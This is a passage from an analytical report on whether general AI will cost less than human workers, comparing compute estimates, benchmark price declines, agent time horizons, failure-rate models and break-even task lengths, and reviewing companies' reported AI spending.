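Boaz stressed how rough these numbers were, but they show how much the starting point matters. His lowest running cost, $100 an hour, is 2,500 times less than the $250,000 an hour estimated from the brain. An employer would have rejected both in 2022, but a fourfold improvement would have cut the lower one to $25 an hour.

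### How the estimates compare with present models

OpenAI's GPT-5 is cheaper than any of these estimates on the work it can already do. In GDPval, its fee was 29 cents for each hour of professional work it completed successfully, enough to rent an H100 for about seven minutes at $2.50 an hour. Averaged over the full hour, that is 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, nearly a million times less than the lower brain estimate of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders and about a ninth of Cotra's starting figure.

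This calculation is crude, because it treats the whole fee as chip rent. Newer chips probably do more arithmetic per dollar, and two years of progress at 27% a year would raise the figure to about 1.9 × 10^14. OpenAI also loses money, so the fee might not cover the computing. But even if the computing cost ten times the fee, the figure would be around 2 × 10^15, still at the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

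The comparison doesn't show what general AI will cost, because GPT-5 isn't general AI. It succeeded at only 39% of the GDPval assignments, which took professionals less than seven hours on average and came with written instructions. A year-long project, or a job where nobody can say clearly what they want, may need much more computing per hour.

A budget of $25 an hour is enough to rent ten H100s, which provide about 86 times as much computing as 29 cents buys. If the rest of cognitive work needs less than 86 times as much computing per hour as the GDPval assignments that GPT-5 completed, general AI could run for under $25 an hour even at 2023 chip prices. Otherwise, chips or software will have to improve first. An agent that works for days and repeatedly checks and redoes its work could conceivably use 86 times as much. That is still a far smaller obstacle than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders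 described, and model prices have been falling.

Including human review, GPT-5's successful work costs about $33 per hour of human work it replaces, above the $25 limit. But nearly all of that is the reviewer's pay, which has little to do with how brains compare with chips.

None of this contradicts their hardware forecast. The 29-cent calculation uses the 2023 chip price, and the cost is low because the models use far less computing than they estimated for a brain. They named this as the only likely route to cheap AI, and if the pattern holds for harder work, their mistake was to give it too low a probability.

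The lower training estimate of $700 billion also seems less impossible than it did in 2023. It is less than the $828 billion that four large technology companies and SpaceX may invest in 2026, although that money pays for many things besides one model. The upper estimate of $70 quadrillion is still far from affordable.

The comparison with brains is least useful for running costs, because a developer can spend more on training to spend less on inference. Sanders made this point about self-driving cars. A system trained on a billion miles of driving might need very little computing on the road, whereas a person learns to drive in a few dozen hours and uses the same brain to learn and to drive. A language model has likewise trained on far more text than anyone could read, and its developer paid for that training once. The brain shows how much computing is enough for general intelligence, but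 an AI might need less than that for each hour of work.

The cost of training could matter more for jobs that people have to keep learning. Suppose an AI accountant had to retrain every month to keep up with a client's habits, staff and unwritten rules. Part of the training cost would then become a running cost, which the employer would pay separately for each client.

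## The case that general AI will soon cost less than people

Most of what an accountant knows about accounting applies to any client, and a developer has to teach an AI that general knowledge only once. Every human accountant needs years of school, a degree and then practice, all of which somebody has to pay for. A trained model is a file, and sending a copy to another data centre costs a few cents at most.

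The case for cheap general AI begins with the fact that an AI, unlike a person, can be copied after it has learned something. Suppose a developer trained an AI with the talents of John von Neumann, a mathematician who also did important work in physics, economics and computing. A company planning a chemical factory could run a dozen copies and have one study chemical engineering, another tax law and another industrial robots. Running the copies while they learn would cost money. If learning accountancy took 1,000 hours at $25 an hour, it would cost $25,000. But the developer could save the trained copy and sell it to 10,000 firms, which would bring the cost of learning down to $2.50 per firm.

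Each firm's copy would still have to learn that firm's own habits and unwritten rules. If this took 100 hours a year, it would cost $2,500, or $1.25 for each hour of a 2,000-hour working year. If it took 100 hours every month, it would add $15 an hour. Copying is therefore a much bigger advantage in jobs where most of the knowledge is the same at every firm.

A copy can also work day and night. A year has 8,760 hours, more than four times as many as a full-time employee works. A chip that costs its owner $21,900 a year works out at $2.50 an hour if it is always busy, but almost $11 if it is busy for only 2,000 hours. Some jobs have no work to do at night, though a data centre can serve customers in other time zones or save less urgent tasks for those hours.

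A copied model still needs chips to run on. In October 2026 Epoch AI argued that the computing capacity being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be enough work for them. If there is, demand for chips will raise the rent on them, and the agents could stay expensive to run for a while.

### Spreading the training cost

To make a profit, the developer also has to include a share of the training cost in the hourly price. To recover $10 billion at $10 an hour, it has to sell one billion human-equivalent hours, a year's work for 500,000 people. At 10 cents an hour, it has to sell 100 billion hours, a year's work for 50 million people, or about 1.4% of the world's workers.

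How many hours a model sells depends on how long customers keep using it:

$$\text{training cost per hour} = \frac{\text{training cost}}{\text{hours sold per year} \times \text{years in use}}$$

The table applies this to a model that costs $10 billion to train.

| Hours sold per year | In use for 4 months | In use for 1 year | In use for 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $30 | $10 | $5 |
| 10 billion | $3 | $1 | $0.50 |
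| 100 billion | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.05 |

A developer can lose the chance to recover a model's training cost well before it withdraws the model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by a few months to a year. Once an open-weight model catches up, data centres can sell the same work for little more than the cost of running the model. A developer that charges an extra $3 an hour to pay for training will then lose customers. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* likewise expresses doubt that developers can make large profits from a lead that may not last.

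The same article asks why anyone would adopt AI now if it will soon be better and cheaper. A firm that pays by the token has less reason to wait than one buying a machine, because it can switch to a cheaper model next month and lose only the effort it spent setting up the first one.

Short-lived models are mainly a problem for investors, since employers benefit when competition pushes the price down. But the argument would fail if investors who lost money on one model refused to fund the next, and nobody built general AI as a result.

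### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

General AI could cost much more than a person when it first appears and still become cheap within a few years. Whether it does depends on how the fixed-capability price, which is the price of reaching a given level of performance, changes over time. Researchers usually measure performance with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One of the most popular is GPQA Diamond, a doctorate-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology.

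Epoch AI looked at prices from late 2021 to early 2025 on six benchmarks. For each score, it found the cheapest model at each date that had reached that score, then fitted a trend to the prices. In 2023, GPT-4 answered 33% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. By December 2024, a small model, Phi 4, scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens. According to the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold each year.

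Prices for other scores and benchmarks fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines all started after January 2024, and using only prices since then raises the median to 200-fold.

These figures are less certain than they sound. A trend near the top of the range, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, is based on four models released within seven months. Over that time the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents. The trend's figure of almost 900-fold a year comes from extrapolating those seven months to a full year.

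Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They can be cheap per token but expensive per question because they use so many tokens. When Epoch AI checked the cost of running whole benchmarks for six of its trends, it found similar declines. The biggest difference was in a trend where the cost fell 400-fold a year per token but 200-fold a year for the whole benchmark.

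Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models and measured the whole bill. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted an equation of this form, where *t* is time in years:

$$\log(\text{cost of running the benchmark}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{score} + \beta_2 \times t$$

β₂ gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. If it is −2.3, the cost falls tenfold every year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell fivefold to tenfold a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The software result is the least certain because it comes from only 19 models, compared with 93 for GPQA Diamond, the science test.

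This estimate of the decline excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. With those models included, the decline is roughly half as fast. The rate also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Roodman and Bye (2026) give a more recent estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of a longer Epoch AI report. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, including a test of chess, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. They say this is about four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing. Their article refers to the past five years, but Tom's Hardware notes that the measurements begin in 2023 and that the earlier part is an extrapolation.

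In Roodman and Bye's example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, by their dates, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calls this a roughly 725-fold fall. That is about 80-fold a year, far above the average. But Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released only the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI released o3 itself in April, so either the 30-cent figure is for o3-mini or the fall took closer to 15 months.

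### A much slower estimate

By contrast, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token at constant ability fell by only about 40%, or 1.7-fold, a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and used 4,605 benchmark scores to give each model a single ability rating.

Developers rarely cut the price of a model they already sell. They release a better one at about the same price, which is why Zhu found that the price of a given model fell by only 7% a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. The whole 40% comes from customers getting a more capable model for their money.

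Part of the gap between Zhu and the other studies arises because Zhu's index is an average for the whole market, while the others follow the cheapest model at each level, which is what a cost-conscious employer would buy. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above the median ability of January 2025, and its price per token fell by just 37% a year. Above the 75th percentile, it fell by 57% a year. The level of ability may explain some of the remaining gap, since the price in Gundlach and colleagues' lowest band also fell only 1.7-fold a year. The number of tokens may also explain some of it, because a new model that needs half as many tokens per question halves the bill at the same price per token.

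Zhu tried to settle this by estimating the price per completed task, but failed. On a logarithmic scale, one series rises by 0.31 a year from April 2025, another rises by 0.79 from September 2025, and a third falls by 0.48 from March 2026. The margins of error are so wide that each trend could be a rise or a fall. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. In November 2026 Zhu withdrew the per-task result published in August. In the new version, Zhu says the data can't be used to test Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because they include only 14 of the 87 models on which that figure is based.

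The choice between these rates matters a great deal. If AI can first do a job at *k* times the human price and then gets *g* times cheaper every year, it matches the human price after

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

| Starting price, compared with a person | 1.7-fold fall a year | 5-fold | 13-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.5 years | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
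| 100 times | 9 years | 2.9 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 13.5 years | 4.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |

A starting price of 1,000 times the human one is plausible. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its high setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. If a person paid $60 an hour could solve one in three minutes, their work would cost $3. An AI that started at 1,000 times the human price would match it in less than five years at any of the three faster rates. At Zhu's rate, a model from 2024 would take until the late 2030s.

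### Whether prices will keep falling

Some of the fall in prices comes from competition, which can't keep lowering them once they are close to cost. A seller charging twice its cost, for example, can halve its price only once unless its costs fall. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year. They looked only at open-weight models, which should sell for little more than the cost of the chips because many companies can offer them, and then removed the effect of falling chip prices. If the total fall is fivefold to tenfold a year, cheaper chips and competition together contribute a factor of about 1.7 to 3.3.

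The fall in AI prices already shows signs of slowing. *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ about Epoch AI's report, says that prices fell by 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter after two years (fivefold a year). On some benchmarks the price also stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, so an employer can't count on the price of any one kind of work falling steadily. In Zhu's index the whole fall took place in 2025, half of it in two months when cheap new models arrived, and there was none between January and July 2026.

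Even at the slower of the two quarterly rates, prices would fall fivefold each year, and a system that started at 100 times the human price would match it in about three years.

List prices may also be misleading because they need not cover costs. Developers can sell at a loss to win customers, and Zhu warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may put list prices far from cost. Suppose today's prices cover only half the cost of serving customers, and developers double them to break even. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the doubling would undo a little over three months of decline. At Zhu's rate, it would undo 16 months. A constant subsidy therefore makes little difference if the underlying trend is fast. A growing subsidy is a more serious problem because it would make costs appear to fall when they hadn't. List prices could also overstate what large customers pay, since they may get discounts.

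Benchmark prices may not be a reliable guide to the price of work. Epoch AI warns that developers may accidentally train models on test questions, or use their knowledge of a test to prepare models for it. A cheap model that has seen the answers will score better on the test than on new problems, so it will look like better value than it is. Zhu checked nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models, and six showed patterns consistent with such a leak. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it slowed the estimated fall in price to about 30% a year.

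A job also includes work that multiple-choice exams don't test, such as figuring out what the client wants. A cheaper model doesn't make human review cheaper. On the GDPval assignments, where review is nearly the whole cost, a 13-fold cut in GPT-5's fee would save an employer about 27 cents per hour of professional work. Employers would save far more with an AI reviewer they could trust.

### Buyers who move on to better models

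Older abilities get cheaper while the newest ones get more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on a benchmark rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, about half the improvement in scores over time was associated with higher spending, so scores would have risen about half as fast if the cost of the test had stayed constant.

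The pattern continued in 2026. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $5 and $30 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the 100 tasks in *RoTA-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, cost $359 with Astra, $170 with Sol, and $29 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from the GPQA example. A company that always buys the best model may pay more even though what it could do last year has become cheaper.

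Those who expect cheap general AI have a good reply to this, which is that general AI is a fixed level of ability. Once a system can do nearly all cognitive work, an employer with an ordinary job to fill doesn't need a better one and can wait for the first one's price to fall. Tabarrok adds that the leading developers' new models are also cheaper to run than their old ones at any given level of performance, so the models that raise the best performance also lower the price of lesser performance.

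The reply is weaker for competitive work. A law firm whose opponents use a better model may have to buy it too, just as it now pays for better lawyers. In trading, advertising and computer security, the ability an employer needs could keep rising as long as developers keep selling better models. These employers would compare wages with the price of the newest model.

New abilities may also stay expensive for some time. Developers now improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who has estimated what AI agents cost per hour, Epoch AI agreed that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models make good use of longer outputs. Harder tasks often need more steps and therefore more tokens. But Epoch AI also thought that reinforcement learning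 had probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that there was little data on how it scales.

Failed attempts can still make the most capable models expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks than any other model and was by far the most expensive. It cost an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. For every model in the test, at least 83% of the money went on tasks it never solved. Including failures, Astra therefore cost at least $594 per solved task, not counting the cost of checking the results. A 13-fold fall from that price would save an employer almost $550 per task, while the same fall from GPT-5's 76 cents an attempt would save less than a dollar.

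## Whether longer tasks cost AI agents more per hour

AI agents can finish much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, and part of the reason could be higher spending on each task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the 50% time horizon had been doubling about every 207 days. If the cost of each task grew at the same pace, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost the same as before. If the cost grew faster, agents would become less competitive with people on price even as they took on longer tasks.

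### Ord's hourly rates

Toby Ord raised the possibility that longer tasks cost AI agents more per hour in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He pointed out that over seven years models had grown 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. Developers had also made models far more efficient, so the net effect on cost wasn't obvious.

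Ord wanted to know the hourly cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task's cost divided by its length. He used a METR chart that plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent. Dividing the money spent by the horizon at any point gives an hourly rate, so a model that needs $240 to reach a two-hour horizon costs $120 an hour. He couldn't use METR's total spending because METR keeps paying for tokens until a model stops improving, and sometimes well past that point.

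As the budget grows, a model's hourly rate falls, then rises because extra money buys less and less. Ord calls the lowest rate the model's sweet spot. He also marks a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

| | Lower hourly rate | Higher hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | $120 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 for 1.5-hour tasks |
| GPT-5 | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for two-hour tasks |
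| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its progress stalls |

GPT-5's two rates imply a cost of about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The last 75 minutes of its horizon therefore cost about $230, or $184 an hour, which is more than the engineer charges. These rates are also for tasks that the agent fails half the time. Counting the failures doubles the rates, so o3 at its limit costs $700 for each hour of successful work.

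Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledged that the data were limited. The chart covers only a selection of models, and he didn't plot their hourly costs against their release dates. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of an earlier model, o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. If o3 really cost a quarter as much, its rate at the limit would be about $88 an hour, which is less than the engineer's.

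Newer models have replaced all of these, so the dollar figures are out of date. But the last small gain in performance is still expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research and development tasks in June and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 0.790, at an average of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50, so a 2% higher score cost more than five times as much. Even so, $89.90 would pay Ord's engineer for only 45 minutes.

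### Redwood Research's reply

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that agents are becoming less affordable. It finds that the cost of AI relative to human labour, measured at the 50% time horizon, hasn't risen with successive frontier models. It also finds that the longer tasks agents complete aren't more expensive relative to human labour than the shorter ones, and that capping spending at a fraction of what a person would cost barely slows the growth in time horizons.

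The first finding uses the same point on the curve as Ord's definition of hourly cost, but it compares a different set of models. Ord looked for a correlation across a mixed group, in which errors in the prices of a few OpenAI models could produce much of the pattern. Redwood follows the frontier from one model to the next, which comes closer to testing whether costs are rising over time.

The finding about completed tasks is weaker than it sounds because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose every attempt costs 5% of the human price, regardless of the task's length. If half the attempts at short tasks succeed, each success costs 10% of the human price once failures are included. If only one in twenty attempts at long tasks succeeds, each success costs 100% of the human price. A comparison of completed tasks alone would still put both at 5%.

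The spending cap is the best test of Ord's conclusion. If horizons grow almost as fast when agents can spend only a fraction of what a human would cost, heavy spending can't explain most of the growth. Each model could still be poor value on the longest tasks it can do. On Ord's figures, a cap at about a ninth of the engineer's wage would cut GPT-5's horizon from two hours to 45 minutes, a loss of nearly ten months of progress at Kwa and colleagues' rate. But if each new model lost about the same proportion, affordable agents would stay about ten months behind the best ones rather than falling further behind as Ord expected.

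That could change if newer models make better use of large budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that tests with a fixed token budget can miss abilities that appear only at larger budgets, and warned that such tests may miss more as models advance. In that case, the gap between what is possible and what is affordable would widen.

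Another objection, from Epoch AI, is that Ord's comparison leaves out later price falls, because every model he considered was among the best when it came out. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reaching a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The later tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds. Ord's claim about new models could still be true, but falling prices limit how long an employer would have to wait for an affordable one.

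### METR's expenditure horizon

*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, July 2026) compares more directly what agents and people achieve with the same money. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

METR first estimated what it costs to have people make training 1% faster. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who said that six of their improvements had taken about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every improvement, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%, which at $150 an hour is $2,400, and rounded this to $2,500.

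It then gave six models up to $10,000 each for tokens and chips, and up to five days to work. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and ended with a version about 1.5% faster than the one it started from. People had put roughly $250,000 worth of labour into the speedrun by then.

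Running an agent twice doesn't make it do twice as well, even if it beats people on a $1,000 budget. METR explains that if an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second run mostly finds the same ones, while people can still find the rest. This is also why the results depend so much on the assumed price of human work.

| Assumed human price of a 1% improvement | $1,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
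|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

Cutting the human price by 60% shortens Opus 4.8's horizon by 96%. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, since contributors also drew on published research and hundreds of hours of casual thinking. If so, the true horizons are longer.

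Other choices also put the agents at a disadvantage. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave each agent constant access to 32 chips and the agents used them wastefully. The human price excludes chips, although the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on them. METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would lengthen the horizons dramatically. The starting point also included some improvements that AI had already found, which left fewer easy ones to find.

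However, the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected the rest mostly because it was tuned too closely to the exact target. METR also can't rule out that developers had trained their models on this problem. And it tested agents only on their own, so a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results underwhelming but notes that the newest models could change that. The study covers only work in which the score can always improve a little. Many other jobs can be finished, and an agent's cost on those depends on how often it finishes them.

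### What failure adds to the cost of long tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how agents fail. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. This is what would happen if a task were a chain of steps and one mistake ruined the whole chain. An agent with a 50% time horizon of *T* hours then succeeds at a task of length *L* with probability

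$$p = 2^{-L/T}$$

Doubling a task's length squares the agent's success rate, so if *T* is two hours, the agent completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks.

Suppose AI costs *k* for each hour of work it attempts and a person costs *w*. A success takes 2^(*L*/*T*) attempts on average. Leaving out the cost of checking for now, the break-even rule says that AI is cheaper when

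$$kL \times 2^{L/T} < wL \qquad\text{or}\qquad L < T \log_2\frac{w}{k}$$

With *T* = 2 hours, *w* = $120 and *k* = $5, the break-even length is 9.2 hours. An attempt at a task that long costs about $46, but only one in 24 attempts succeeds, so each success costs about $1,100, the same as paying a person to do the task. An agent that costs 1/24 as much per hour as a person therefore has no cost advantage on a task only slightly longer than a working day.

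A tenfold price cut raises the break-even length to 15.8 hours, while doubling *T* raises it to 18.3. Doubling *T* doubles the break-even length, but each halving of the price adds only *T* hours. A more reliable agent can therefore be worth a higher hourly rate. In this example, the agent with the four-hour horizon could cost up to $24.50 an hour, nearly five times as much as the other agent, before its break-even length fell back to 9.2 hours. Even if Ord is right that hourly rates rise as horizons lengthen, the tasks on which AI is cheaper than people could still be getting longer.

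Reliability matters even more when a person has to check the agent's work. Suppose a person spends a fifth of the task's length reviewing each attempt, which costs $24 per hour of work attempted. The break-even length then falls from 9.2 hours to 4.1. Making the agent ten times cheaper adds only half an hour, because most of the cost is now the reviewer's wage. Doubling *T* still doubles the break-even length, to 8.2 hours.

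Newer agents have much longer horizons than two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If *T* were 16 hours and prices stayed the same, the break-even length would be about 73 hours without checking and 33 hours with it, so a person would still be cheaper for a month-long project.

The model also assumes that people never fail, which understates the cost of human labour. People succeeded on only about half of METR's 1.5-hour tasks. If an employer pays for two human attempts per success, the effective wage doubles, and the break-even length rises by another *T* hours.

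### Checkpoints and recovery from errors

If an employer can divide a long task into parts and check each one before the next begins, they can catch a mistake early and redo only that part instead of the whole task.

If the agent with the two-hour horizon attempted a 24-hour task in one piece, it would succeed once in 4,096 attempts, at a cost of almost $500,000 per success. If the task were split into twelve two-hour parts, each part would take two attempts on average, and the AI would cost $240. An engineer paid $120 an hour would also have to check each of the 24 attempts, which would cost $720 at 15 minutes per check. The total would be $960, a third of the $2,880 that a person would cost.

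| Time between checks | Total cost of the 24-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | about $1,190 |
| 2 hours | $960 |
| 4 hours | $1,200 |
| 8 hours | $3,360 |

An engineer who checks the agent's work every hour wastes time reviewing good work, but one who checks every eight hours lets the agent build on its mistakes for too long. When software can do the checking, as with automatic tests written by programmers, frequent checks cost almost nothing, so even long tasks can be cheap.

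Some work is hard to divide into shorter tasks. METR tries to use tasks that can't be trivially split into independent parts, so it counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals another problem. The first few hours of such work may look fine even if the approach is wrong.

An agent can also notice and repair a mistake itself. If it repaired half the errors that would have ruined the task, its failure rate would halve and *T* would double. Kwa and colleagues compared failed attempts by an older and a newer model and found that the older one tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked, while the newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

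Whether it is better to continue a faulty attempt or start again depends on the agent as well as the task. *Infrathon* (2026) had two models optimise AI infrastructure and compared one long run with two or four shorter ones that used the same total computing time. The long run did better in nine of twelve comparisons, including all six tasks for Astra but only three of six for Claude. Four short runs did slightly better than one long run on the smallest tasks, which suggests that continuing matters most when there is more to build on.

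### Whether agents become more reliable as they go

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Hamilton (2026) had refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change with the length of the task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result, which was that the rate falls. The curve can be written as

$$p = 2^{-(L/T)^{\kappa}}$$

The failure rate is constant if *κ* (kappa) is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *κ* is below 1. Ord puts *κ* at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. People with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

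The new curve changes the break-even length to *T* × (log₂(*w*/*k*))^(1/*κ*). The table uses the same prices as before.

| Break-even length | Constant rate | Constant rate, with checking | Falling rate (*κ* = 0.6) | Falling rate, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour horizon, AI at $5 an hour | 9.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 25 hours | 6.6 hours |
| AI ten times cheaper | 15.8 hours | 4.6 hours | 63 hours | 8.0 hours |
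| Horizon twice as long | 18.3 hours | 8.2 hours | 51 hours | 13.2 hours |

With a falling rate and no checking, a tenfold price cut helps more than a doubled horizon when *κ* is below about 0.79. With a constant rate, the doubled horizon helps more. It also helps more, even with a falling rate, if a person has to check every attempt.

Agents' failure rates may not really fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same success curve as a falling failure rate. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a one-hour horizon, and half are easy, with an eight-hour horizon, and its failure rate is constant on each kind. Its overall success rate is 55% at two hours, 38% at four and 25% at eight. If one constant failure rate applied to all tasks, an agent with a 55% success rate at two hours would have a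 9% success rate at eight. The agent seems to become more reliable because nearly all of its successes on longer tasks are on the easy kind.

Repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations. If every task of a given length were equally hard and the agent succeeded half the time, two attempts at the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time. Both would succeed more often if some tasks were easy and others impossible. Zhao used this idea on METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For five leading models in an older version of the data, the results were evidence against a falling rate. In the newer version, the results depended on how METR had obtained its human times. The method also relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and the results might mean only that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

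According to METR's figures, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its first attempt at a randomly chosen task has a 50% chance of success, but a second attempt after a failure has only a one in six chance. On a two-hour task that would cost $240 to do by hand, the second attempt saves an average of $40 in labor. It is worth making if it costs $10, but not if it also needs $48 of checking.

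The break-even lengths in the table still hold for an employer who lets the agent try each task once and gives the ones it fails to a person. But retrying adds much less to the savings than the model implies.

All these calculations hold only if someone can tell whether an attempt has succeeded. If nobody can, the employer needs an agent that almost never fails, which limits it to much shorter tasks. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability would have a 99% horizon of less than two minutes. With a *κ* of 0.6, it would be about six seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, but that it's impossible to tell from the data which is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

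## What employers pay for AI and for people

In April and May 2026, several news articles claimed that AI had become more expensive than human workers. Most relied on examples from Nvidia, Uber and Microsoft. Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (Axios, *AI can cost more than human workers now*). Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Microsoft reportedly began cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (Angelo, *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*, 2026).

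A company can spend more on AI than on payroll even if AI does each hour's worth of work for far less than a person. Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and an agent does an hour's worth of engineering for $5. If the company gives its agents 30 hours' worth of work for every hour it pays an engineer, it spends $150 on AI for every $120 on staff. Whether AI costs more than people depends on what each costs to do the same work to an acceptable standard, and none of the three reports makes that comparison.

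### What the three companies were paying for

A team that builds AI models, as Catanzaro's does, needs chips to train and test them however many people it employs. Even if the team spends more on computing than on wages, that doesn't make AI an expensive substitute for its employees.

Uber was spending on AI tools three times as fast as it had planned. How that spending compares with its engineers' pay depends on the size of the original budget. A budget of 2% of their pay would mean Uber was now spending 6%, while a budget of 40% would mean it was spending 120%, more than it paid the engineers.

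Uber ranked teams by how much they used AI, so some of its AI spending probably went on work it would never have paid a person to do. At Meta, where an employee built a similar ranking of colleagues, staff used 60 trillion Claude tokens in 30 days, according to Tech Brew's *AI is so expensive that humans look cheap again*. Such rankings give people a reason to run agents on almost anything. The extra work may still be valuable, since a company can try out ideas that weren't worth a week of a programmer's time. But this work saves no wages, so the company has to compare its AI bill with what the work earns.

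Microsoft moved its engineers from one AI product to another, GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding tool from its own subsidiary, and didn't go back to doing the work by hand. Angelo's headline says AI is more expensive than employees, but the article gives no figure for what either cost Microsoft.

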